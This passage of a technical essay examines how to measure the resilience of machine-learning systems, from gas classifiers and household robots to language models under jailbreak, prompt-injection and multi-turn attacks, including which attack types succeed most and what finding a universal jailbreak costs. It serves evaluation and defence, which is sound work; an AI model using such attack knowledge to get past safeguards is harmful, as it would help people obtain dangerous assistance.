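For lasting changes, then, the term "recovery" makes sense only for the model together with the people and processes that detect the problem, retrain the model and redeploy it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take this view of deployed AI in general in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They count data, software, tools and human oversight as parts of the system, treat retraining as a repair, and include the mean times to detect and repair a failure among their measures of recoverability.

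Suppose a company takes 10 days to notice a fall in the model's performance, 14 to label enough new files, 1 to retrain and 3 to test and install the update, for a total recovery time of 28 days. Halving the training time would save half a day, while noticing the fall after two days would save eight.

Recovery time depends on the process around a model as well as on the model itself. The same detector might take 5 days to recover at one company and 50 at another, so a recovery time alone is little help in choosing a model. A fair comparison gives every candidate the same alarms, labels and computers, so that any remaining difference comes from the models, for example because one needs fewer new labels than another. An evaluation can also hold the model fixed and vary the process. *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system* does this with an image classifier based on ResNet-18,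 reporting its accuracy under injected faults for different configurations of the software that deploys and maintains it.

### Gas classifiers with failing sensors

*RESMETRIC* introduces a tool of the same name that calculates resilience measures from any series of scores between 0 and 1. Its example is software that identifies gases in a pipe using sensors that degrade over time. It compares four classifiers over 136 data points each:

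- a support vector machine that nobody updates after training
- a support vector machine that learns from the previous batch of data
- support vector machines in a "lifelong learning" loop, which adapts them as the data change
- an ensemble of models in the same kind of loop

Some of the tool's measures do not require knowing where a dip begins, including the area under the performance curve divided by the length of the period, and the time spent below a threshold, here an accuracy of 0.8. The classifier without updates was below 0.8 throughout and got worse, while the other three stayed above 0.8 until near the end. The result is clear, but a plain average and a chart would have shown much the same.

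Other measures apply to each dip: the lowest score, the level regained and the recovery rate, which is 1 divided by the length of the dip. The tool can define a dip as the stretch between two neighbouring peaks or as any stretch below a threshold, or it can fit straight lines to find the steady periods between dips. With the peak method, the ensemble and the lifelong learning system had similar results, and the classifier without updates typically recovered more slowly.

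The tool also measures "antifragility", meaning improvement in resilience from one dip to the next. The classifier without updates scored highest, although it was the worst of the four by any ordinary standard. With the method based on peaks, the lifelong learning system came last. With the method based on straight lines, it had only one dip, so there was no change to calculate. The score of the classifier without updates almost doubled under that method, and the other two scored 0. The measure depends only on changes between dips, so a consistently poor classifier can outscore a consistently good one. *RESMETRIC* acknowledges that this simple version of antifragility may not be sufficient.

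Another flaw is that the tool's combined score can favour the model with the larger total loss. The score multiplies several measures, including the lowest score, the extent of recovery and "rapidity", which is the average slope of the recovery divided by the average slope of the fall. Suppose two models each fall by 0.40 and take two weeks to recover, but one falls in a day and the other over two weeks. Rapidity is 1/14 for the sudden fall and 1 for the slow one, and the other factors are equal because the tool divides the lost area by the length of the dip. The model that falls slowly therefore gets a combined score 14 times as high, although its total loss is nearly twice as large (0.80 score-weeks against 0.43).

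### An image classifier attacked and retrained

Worn sensors caused the disruption in the gas example, but Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, caused one deliberately by attacking an image classifier. They then retrained the classifier repeatedly and fitted statistical models to the fall and recovery in its performance. The work grew out of a University of Massachusetts Dartmouth master's thesis, *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023), which models attack and retraining as a game in which the attacker tries to maximize the number of failures and the defender tries to minimize it by retraining.

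Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the steps:

1. Train a neural network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images until it is accurate enough to deploy, which here meant about 70%.
2. Alter images from the remaining 10,000 with FGSM or with PGD, an attack that takes several smaller steps. Choose the strength of the noise at random between 0 and 1.
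3. Mix altered and clean images, test the network on them and record its accuracy and failures.
4. Retrain the network on the mixture and repeat, for example 30 times.

The resilience model predicts the change in accuracy from one round to the next:

$$r(t) = r(t-1) + \Delta r(t), \qquad \Delta r(t) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j x_j(t)$$

where $r(t)$ is accuracy in round $t$, the $x$ values describe conditions such as the strength of the noise, and the $\beta$ values are fitted effects. With invented values, if $\Delta r = 0.03 - 0.20 \times \text{noise}$, a round with noise of 0.5 lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.63, while a round with noise of 0.1 raises it to 0.71. The fitted effects separate conditions that do damage from those that help recovery, which the four quantities of the curve do not.

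Accuracy dropped under attack, then recovered and improved with retraining. The model tracked these changes best when it included interactions, which let one condition change the effect of another. For instance, noise may do more damage when most of the altered images come from PGD. Faddi and colleagues also fitted models from software engineering that predict the cumulative number of failures, here misclassified images. These models were more accurate when they took the conditions into account.

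The study shows that these methods can describe a classifier's recovery, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast one. Zheng and colleagues fitted the failure models to 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%, which is only three rounds in a run of 30. The candidate conditions also include measurements from the round being predicted, such as the network's loss on the images used to calculate its accuracy, and that loss is unknown until the round ends.

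The attacks were also unusual in using noise of strength up to 1, while the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, noise of strength 1 can turn any pixel black or white, and the altered image may no longer show what its label says. The experiment measured time in rounds of retraining. The experimenters already knew about every attack and had the right label for every image, so this measure leaves out the time needed to detect an attack and label the images, which are the slowest parts of a real recovery.

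### Household robots

An embodied agent is software that acts through a body, such as a robot that tidies a kitchen. Benchmarks usually report how often such agents complete their tasks, which does not distinguish an agent that corrects a mistake at once from one that wanders for ten minutes before succeeding. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods on 400 simulated household tasks, with disturbances to the surroundings and the instructions.

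Its measure of rebound is recovery cost, the extra work an agent does between leaving its normal course at step $t_d$ and returning to acceptable progress at step $t_r$:

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\,g_t$$

Here $\Delta\tau_t/\tau^*_t$ is the time a step takes relative to normal, and $g_t$ combines excess planning, excess movement, and lost progress or added risk. $W$ is the normal amount of work left when the disturbance strikes. Suppose an agent needs five recovery steps, each taking twice the normal time with $g_t = 3$. With 10 units of work left, the cost is 30/10 = 3. With 2 units left, it is 30/2 = 15, so the same recovery counts for much more when the disturbance comes late.

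Graceful degradation means getting worse gradually under stress instead of collapsing. The benchmark measures it by stress capacity, the highest level of stress, from 0 to 1, at which the agent still performs acceptably. It compares five aspects of performance (progress, completed subgoals, recovery cost, stability and safety) with minimum requirements and gives each a ratio, which is above 1 when the requirement is met. Performance is acceptable if the average of the worst few ratios is at least 1. If the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the agent fails if the benchmark averages the worst two (0.95) but passes if it averages the worst three (1.03).

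A measure of instability captures how much small changes in instructions or conditions disturb the agent's progress. These are the results for five of the methods:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
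| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |

CoPAL and Reflexion succeed almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost, the extra work it does to recover, is nearly five times as high. The success rate alone doesn't show this difference. Recovery cost alone can also mislead. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods, yet it fails most of its tasks. Recovery cost can be calculated only when an agent gets back on course, so an agent that recovers from easy disturbances but gives up after hard ones could look efficient.

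The benchmark also changed one agent in three ways, each aimed at a different measure. The change aimed at recovery cut recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but lowered task completion in the stress measurements from 0.89 to 0.82. The change aimed at stress raised task completion from 0.83 to 0.92, but also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. These trade-offs are plausible, but the unmodified agent's recovery cost ranged from 36.7 to 59.1 across the three comparisons, a difference almost as large as the improvement from the first change. The comparisons may have used different tasks or disturbances.

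Replacing the language model inside the agents with a stronger one improved their basic performance, but their strengths and weaknesses followed similar patterns. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* concludes that resilience is a property of the whole system, which fits the argument about frozen models. However, the experiments covered only three fairly small language models and ran entirely in a simulator, and another language model judged part of the agents' progress.

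### Choosing the target level

Every measure of depth or loss depends on the target. With a target of 0.90, D and L have equal losses, but with a target of 0.85, D loses 0.31 score-weeks and L loses only 0.20. With a target of 0.80, L loses nothing.

Strzoda and colleagues let the analyst take the expected level from an expert or from average performance before the shock, but warn that the average may add error. The average is reasonable for an airport that handles the same traffic every week, but less so for a classifier that was already declining. Detector A's F1 falls from 0.95 in the first period to 0.80 in the second without any shock. If a supplier's format change in the second period reduced it to 0.60, the fall would be 0.35 from the old level but only 0.20 from the level A would have had anyway. Measuring from the old level would therefore attribute 0.15 of ordinary drift to the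 format change.

The better reference is the score the model would have had without the shock. Strzoda and colleagues can calculate it because their disruptions are simulated. A company can sometimes do the same by converting the files back to the old format and scoring the model on both versions. When the shock is a new malware family, there is no undisturbed version of the data to test, so the company has to forecast the reference, and the forecast's error carries over into the measured loss.

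A fixed requirement, such as 0.75, avoids this problem and is often what the operator cares about. But it doesn't separate shocks from drift, and it counts any fall that stays above the requirement as no loss.

### Finding where a dip starts and ends

The gas classifiers showed how much the results can change with the method for finding dips. Marking where each dip starts and ends by hand makes the results depend on the analyst and takes too long for large amounts of data, so Strzoda and colleagues trained classifiers to find these boundaries.

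Strzoda and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on data from 457 simulations of wireless networks, each lasting 200 seconds. One to three of the network's four transmitters failed at second 40 and came back at second 60 or 80. The classifiers used the last 20 measurements of the share of data packets delivered to assign each moment to a stage. Because performance always returned to its old level, the researchers merged the Adapt and Plan stages. They then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to 270 simulations of an airport in bad weather. LightGBM was among the best of the four types of classifier they tried.

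| LightGBM result | Wireless networks | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for Plan | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| F1 for Absorb | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| F1 for Recover | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Average error in total loss | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Average error in length of the Absorb stage | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| Average error in depth | 0.9% | 10.6% |

(Depth here is the average shortfall during the Absorb stage, not the largest.)

At the airport, queues built up gradually and the classifier detected the start late, missing a period when losses were still small. Omitting that period barely changed total loss but made the rest of the stage look worse on average. Similarly, declaring model D recovered at 0.85 instead of 0.90 shortens its recovery time by 12.5% but reduces total loss by only 1.6%. Total loss is therefore the most dependable of these figures when the boundaries are uncertain, although it doesn't show the difference between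 D and L.

These results may not carry over to classifiers in use. Each simulation had exactly one disruption followed by full recovery, so the method was not tested on overlapping shocks or lasting damage. The simulations also provided a new measurement at every step. A malware team may get only one F1 score a month, based on labels that arrive late and on so few files that the score varies by chance. At that rate, a window of 20 scores would cover 20 months.

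### Too few shocks

Major disruptions are rare, so an average recovery time often rests on a few cases. Suppose a system took 2, 4 and 12 days to recover from three shocks. The average is 6 days, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 19 days. If the system still hasn't recovered from a fourth shock after 20 days, leaving that shock out would make the average far too low. Survival analysis can include it as a recovery that takes at least 20 days.

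Waiting for more shocks does not fully solve the problem, because each repair may change the system. If a team retrains its detector and installs a better alarm after the first shock, the second shock tests a different system. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system remains valid only while its conditions stay materially the same, and that operators should retest whatever a change affects. Averaging recoveries from before and after a repair would hide any benefit of the repair.

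Clustered events also provide less information than the same number of independent events. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall slightly each month, with a slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. That standard error is valid only if the counts vary as much as counts of independent events would. They varied about twice as much, which raises the standard error to 0.016 and makes the improvement indistinguishable from no change. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI still fell after the same correction.

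The usual remedy is to create disruptions on purpose. *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system* generates 100 random versions of a disturbance, applies them all to the same model or data and averages the results. Pan and colleagues recommend similar tests with corrupted inputs, tool failures and attacks, concentrated on the conditions where failures are most likely or most serious. Testing a hundred versions of one fault gives a precise average for that fault, but doesn't show how the system recovers from other kinds. A test that injects and repairs the fault on a schedule also leaves out the time people would need to notice it. To measure its real recovery time, a company has to run some of these tests without warning the team that responds.

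## Language models under attack and under varied prompts

Testers can score a malware detector at any point in an attack or recovery by comparing its classifications with the files' true classes. A language model's answers are harder to score because two good answers to the same question may have few words in common. Testers report the share of answers that are correct or, for dangerous requests, safe. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually use another language model to grade them.

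### Model judges and their errors

Most tests under attack use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Goel and colleagues published version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark for MLCommons in October 2025. A year later, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported on its successor. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test run for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

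Studies define unsafe answers differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on how much it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but includes usable instructions still counts as unsafe.

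All three groups checked their judges against human labels:

| Test | Labelled answers | Unsafe answers judged safe | Safe answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 921 | 17.1% | 29.7% |
| Maple and colleagues | 859 | 16.4% | 37.9% |
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 23.6% | 2.3% |

The two MLCommons judges are designed to favour false alarms over missed unsafe answers. Goel and colleagues rejected one candidate judge that wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe answers but missed 84.8% of unsafe ones.

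If $u$ is the true share of unsafe answers, $m$ the share of those that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it flags, then

$$\text{measured unsafe rate} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f.$$

With $f = 0.379$, even a perfectly safe model would get a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, yet the average rates in version 1.0 were 11% without an attack and 19% with one. The judge must therefore make far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This is reassuring about the judge, but nobody knows its error rate on the answers behind the published results. The same problem affects version 0.5's results without an attack, where the measured unsafe rate was 20%.

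The human labels are uncertain too. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers for version 1.0 and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability of 0.88), but a single person labelled the rest.

### The Resilience Gap

Testers calculate the Resilience Gap by giving a model each prompt in its original form and again after an attack has transformed it, using the same judge throughout. Goel and colleagues took 1,200 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy violations, and applied every attack in their collection to each one. They tested 39 open-weight text models, whose parameters anyone can download, but did not name them.

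The average safe rate fell from 79.9% in ordinary use to 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. According to MLCommons, all 39 models scored worse under attack. On the benchmark's five-grade scale, 29 models dropped by one grade and six by two. Five models that accept images as well as text had a larger average gap, 25.3 points, although one of them was safer under attack.

Version 1.0 names the models it tests, but there are only eight, all open-weight. Maple and colleagues started from about 12,000 public prompts and kept those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely. They then favoured prompts that most of the twelve had answered safely, so that an attack could turn safe answers into unsafe ones. Reviewers picked 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards. The results cover eleven attacks, each a single message from an attacker without access to the model's internals.

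The average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap was much larger in version 0.5, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the difference as progress because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result, so the five larger models must average roughly zero. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

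A negative gap may mean that the model recognized the attack and refused. It may also mean that the model failed to understand a disguised request, in which case a more capable model might do worse, or that the judge failed to understand a disguised answer. Maple and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

They also point out that a developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. This narrows the gap but makes the model less useful. To catch this, Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on security and public safety, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless version and reports how often a model refuses the harmless one. A model that refused everything would have a Resilience Gap of zero but the worst possible refusal score.

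A gap can also appear if the judge's error rates differ between ordinary and attack prompts. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge catches 84% of them in both cases. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to ordinary prompts but 15% of safe answers to attack prompts, the measured unsafe rates are 12.9% and 21.9%. That 9-point gap is larger than the average in version 1.0, even though the attack didn't change how often the model answered unsafely. Maple and colleagues say that answers to attack prompts are harder to judge.

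### What the gap rewards

Suppose one model's safe rate falls from 0.98 to 0.88 under attack and another's from 0.60 to 0.55. The first has twice the gap, 10 points against 5, although it is safer in both conditions. Relative measures don't fix this:

| Safe rate, without and with attack | Gap | Share of safe answers lost | Unsafe rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.10 | 10% | 6.0 |
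| 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% | 1.1 |

A buyer choosing between the two models needs to know each one's safe rate under attack. None of these figures is a reason to prefer the second model, even though the first looks worse in every column.

The same thing happens with hazards in version 1.0:

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
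| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |

Violent crimes have the largest gap of the eleven hazards but the third-lowest unsafe rate under attack. The rates under attack all lie within eight points of one another, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the rates without an attack. Those rates are based on few answers, since with 24 prompts and eight models, 1.6% is three unsafe answers out of 192.

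The gap is also a net figure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely, and an attack makes 15 of those answers unsafe but 12 of the other 20 safe. The gap is only 3 points, although the attack changed 27 verdicts. Counting the changes in each direction would reveal them. Goel and colleagues list this count among the further properties a tester can examine.

Finally, the gap is an average over attacks, whereas a classifier's accuracy under attack is based on the worst permitted change to each case. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and structured-wrapper attacks 32.8%, while most other types produced them between 12% and 15% of the time. Adding more weak attacks to the collection would shrink the gap without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues found a similar spread and concluded that results depend critically on which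 attacks the tester includes.

The gap between how often a model is unsafe with and without an attack is more useful to a developer than to a buyer. If a model is unsafe 20% of the time under attack and 19% without one, the developer should work on its ordinary behaviour first. If the rate without an attack is 2%, the safeguards work on plain requests but the attacks are getting around them.

### Many attempts and many turns

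An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%. The success rate per target can therefore be much higher than the success rate per attempt for the same model.

The AI safety startup Gray Swan reports a rate per target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.16% and 17%. But some targets may be vulnerable to almost any attack and others to none. Without those assumptions,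 Nemotron's rate per attempt could be anywhere from 6.3% to 94.3%.

Attackers can also continue a conversation and adapt to the model's replies. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences that reportedly kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%. People who could converse with the model succeeded on more than 70% of a standard set of harmful requests. Because these attacks were both human and multi-turn, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

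In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Each rate below is a share of all the attacks of one kind on one model.

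| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks much safer than Nova 2 Lite when tested on single prompts, but it is far more vulnerable in longer conversations. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks, by 26 to 35 points.

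Those reversals are a reason for caution about the comparison. An attacker allowed several turns can stop after the first, so with the same requests and opening messages, the chance of eventual success can't be lower than with one turn. The two sets of attacks must therefore differ in more than length, and the difference between a model's two rates doesn't measure what extra turns add. The results still support Conley and Chang's main recommendation, to report both rates, because neither predicts the other well.

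Conley and Chang's margins of error for the multi-turn rates are probably too narrow, because the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, and several attempts within one conversation provide less information than the same number of unrelated attempts. They also give no error rates for the process used to decide which attacks had succeeded.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues express an attacker's effort in dollars. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as reusable combinations of techniques that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each.

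They drew 1,000 random combinations from a collection of 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, on the full 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
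|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The headline costs for Grok and Gemini divide the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, however, and ten minor variants of a single trick are less of a weakness than ten different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding the first one:

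$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{attempts per combination},$$

with an adjustment for near-duplicates. At 2 cents per attempt, if one combination in 50 works and each takes 20 attempts to assess, the cost is $0.02 \times 50 \times 20 = 20$ dollars.

By this method, the cost ranges from \$102 to \$206 for Grok and from \$307 to \$581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Skipping the cheap first screening raises the cost for Gemini in the cyber domain from \$581 to about \$6,200. The models rank in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

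The figure of \$14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of $n$ random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3 in $n$. For 1,000 combinations, that limit is about 1 in 333, and \$14,000 is roughly the cost of finding a working combination at that rate. If Timm and colleagues had tested 2,000 combinations without success, the bound would have doubled. The hundredfold difference between the models therefore depends partly on how many combinations they tested.

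*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result by describing \$58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives \$24 as the cost in the cyber domain, where the estimated cost of finding the first jailbreak is \$206.

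The judge probably undercounted jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of successful attacks in the labelled sample. At that rate, a combination that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, barely above the 75% requirement. Undercounting is unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because the human reviewers found no successful attacks among 200 random answers from earlier versions of those models.

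The dollar figures cover payments for using the models but not the attacker's time or the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, so they understate what a break would cost a beginner. They also exclude attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which a skilled attacker could use. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% were universal for Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an attacker with that expertise would hardly need to search.

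These results, like those for household robots, describe whole systems. When Timm and colleagues sent their harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any attack, the service's filters blocked every request before the model could respond. They did not measure how often the same filters block harmless questions on chemistry or biology.

### Consistency without an attacker

A model may also answer a question correctly once but fail when the question is repeated or reworded. Testing each question only once can't detect this. A stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly on every repeated try and every close variant.

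The stricter score distinguishes models that have the same accuracy on a single attempt but fail in different ways. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions five times. One fails the same three questions every time, so it scores 97% on both measures. The other has an independent 3% chance of failing each attempt, so it gets all five attempts right on only $0.97^5$, or about 86%, of questions. The first model's failures are easy to find and work around, but the second could fail on any question.

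If the tries include variants of a prompt, the stricter score mixes chance differences between tries with sensitivity to wording. A tester can separate the two by repeating each version several times. A consistency score also falls as the number of tries rises, so it means little unless the tester reports that number. For example, the second model would score 74% with ten tries instead of five.

Which score matters depends on how the model is used. The single-try rate is relevant to someone who asks one question and can check the answer, but a company that runs the same task thousands of times has to plan for the failures.

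Repeating a harmful request can also weaken safety. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times without an attack and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

### Fixed models and changing services

A language model that nobody updates can get worse in the same way as a frozen malware detector. For example, an election can change the right answer to the same question about who holds an office. New attacks also appear, and developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

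The harm from a successful attack can also shrink while the model stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four aspects: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how widely it applies, how easy it is to find, and how easy it is to use. The first is measured against other available tools, so a jailbreak that scores 3 on it today could score 0 in 2028 if freely available tools offer the same capability by then.

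To measure how a fixed model's resilience changes over time, a tester would have to keep the model, prompts and judge the same and repeat the test each year with new attacks. The two MLCommons versions can't be used to measure this because everything changed between them, and Conley and Chang describe their study as a snapshot.

Companies that offer models as online services can change them at any time, and even announced updates can help in one area and hurt in another. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that expert combinations found in biology fell from 10 to 0, but the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. A setting can matter as much as a new version. Switching on reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate of Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, and customers of a product built on the model might be unable to see which setting it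 uses. Models can also become unavailable. Maple and colleagues selected ten models and lost two when the company hosting them changed its catalogue.

The practical way to detect unannounced changes to a model is to rerun a fixed set of private prompts and compare the results, but small changes are hard to detect this way. If 10% of answers to 500 prompts are unsafe, two independent runs on an unchanged model can differ by 3.7 percentage points by chance.

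Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the success rate of any of the three most effective types of single-turn attack rises by more than 3 points. They base this threshold on the margin of error for all 2,006 prompts, which is at most 2.1 points. A single type of attack has far fewer prompts. With 200 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the margin is 6.4 points, so their rule would often hold back a model that had not become worse.

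### How attack collections age

Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train their models to refuse them. Timm and colleagues therefore expected widely shared prompts to have lost much of their effect, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms instead of copying the prompts. Maple and colleagues sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates reported by an attack's inventors. They suggest that newer models may resist older attacks, but also mention that definitions of success differ and that some attacks are tuned to one model and don't transfer to others.

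A better score on an old collection is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a model's safe rate on an old public collection rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in a year, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 on newly written attacks of the same types. Only 4 of the 15 points carry over to attacks the developer has not seen. An evaluator would have to test on both collections to find this, because the gain in resilience would look much larger on the old one alone.

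Benchmark owners have responded by keeping material private. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard based on 1,000 human-written prompts, has been marked deprecated since January 2025. The company's *Fortress* combines public prompts with a private set. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks and the details of their judge, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers can't tune models to either. Their starting prompts are public, but they plan to replace them with private ones.

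Keeping test attacks secret slows how quickly they become outdated but makes results harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether a private collection resembles the attacks people actually use, or whether the judge mis-scores certain models' answers. Maple and colleagues offer authorized auditors access to the full evidence, and one MLCommons member has already reviewed how they implemented the attacks. Private collections can also leak or go out of date as attackers change methods. Replacing the attacks keeps the test relevant, but testers then have to run some models on both the old and new collections to compare scores across years.

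## One resilience score or several

Tests of attack, age and recovery give a buyer several numbers for each model, but the buyer still has to choose one model. These are the main results for the three malware detectors:

| Detector | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.725 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Each detector is best in one column, so all three vendors can truthfully claim to have won a test.

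### The case for a single number

A buyer choosing a product has to turn a table of scores into a ranking, and a regulator has to turn it into an approval or a refusal, even if neither writes down how. Writing the formula down lets outsiders check it. If the buyer also sets it before testing, vendors can't argue afterwards that the measure they scored best on matters most.

The problem gets worse as the table includes more metrics. Suppose ten vendors sell equally good detectors, and each is equally likely to come first on each of ten independent metrics. Any one vendor then has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) of coming first on at least one.

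The most common formula is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

| Weights for accuracy, accuracy under attack and AUT | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

### What the weights decide

Any of the three detectors can score highest, depending on the weights. With equal weights, a point of accuracy under attack counts as much as a point of ordinary accuracy, and with the weights in the second row it counts eight times as much. A bank that criminals target every day and a school with a few old computers could reasonably choose different weights, but neither can tell from a published score of 0.83 which weights produced it.

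A tester can show how much the ranking depends on the weights. If every possible set of three weights is equally likely, B comes first about 70% of the time and A about 3%, so B is a sensible default for a buyer with no strong view. C overtakes B once accuracy under attack counts for more than 55% of the total, if accuracy and AUT share the rest equally.

Equal weights also favor the measures that vary most between detectors. The three detectors differ by only 0.05 in ordinary accuracy but by 0.40 in accuracy under attack, so ordinary accuracy hardly affects the equal-weight ranking. A common remedy is to rescale each column so that the worst detector gets 0 and the best gets 1. The averages are then 0.49 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.33 for C, which moves A from last place to second.

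Rescaling makes each detector's score depend on which other detectors are in the table. Suppose a fourth vendor enters a detector that has an accuracy of only 0.50 and matches the lowest existing scores in the other two columns. The rescaled accuracies of A, B and C are now almost the same, and C's average rises to 0.63, ahead of A's 0.49, although neither A nor C has changed.

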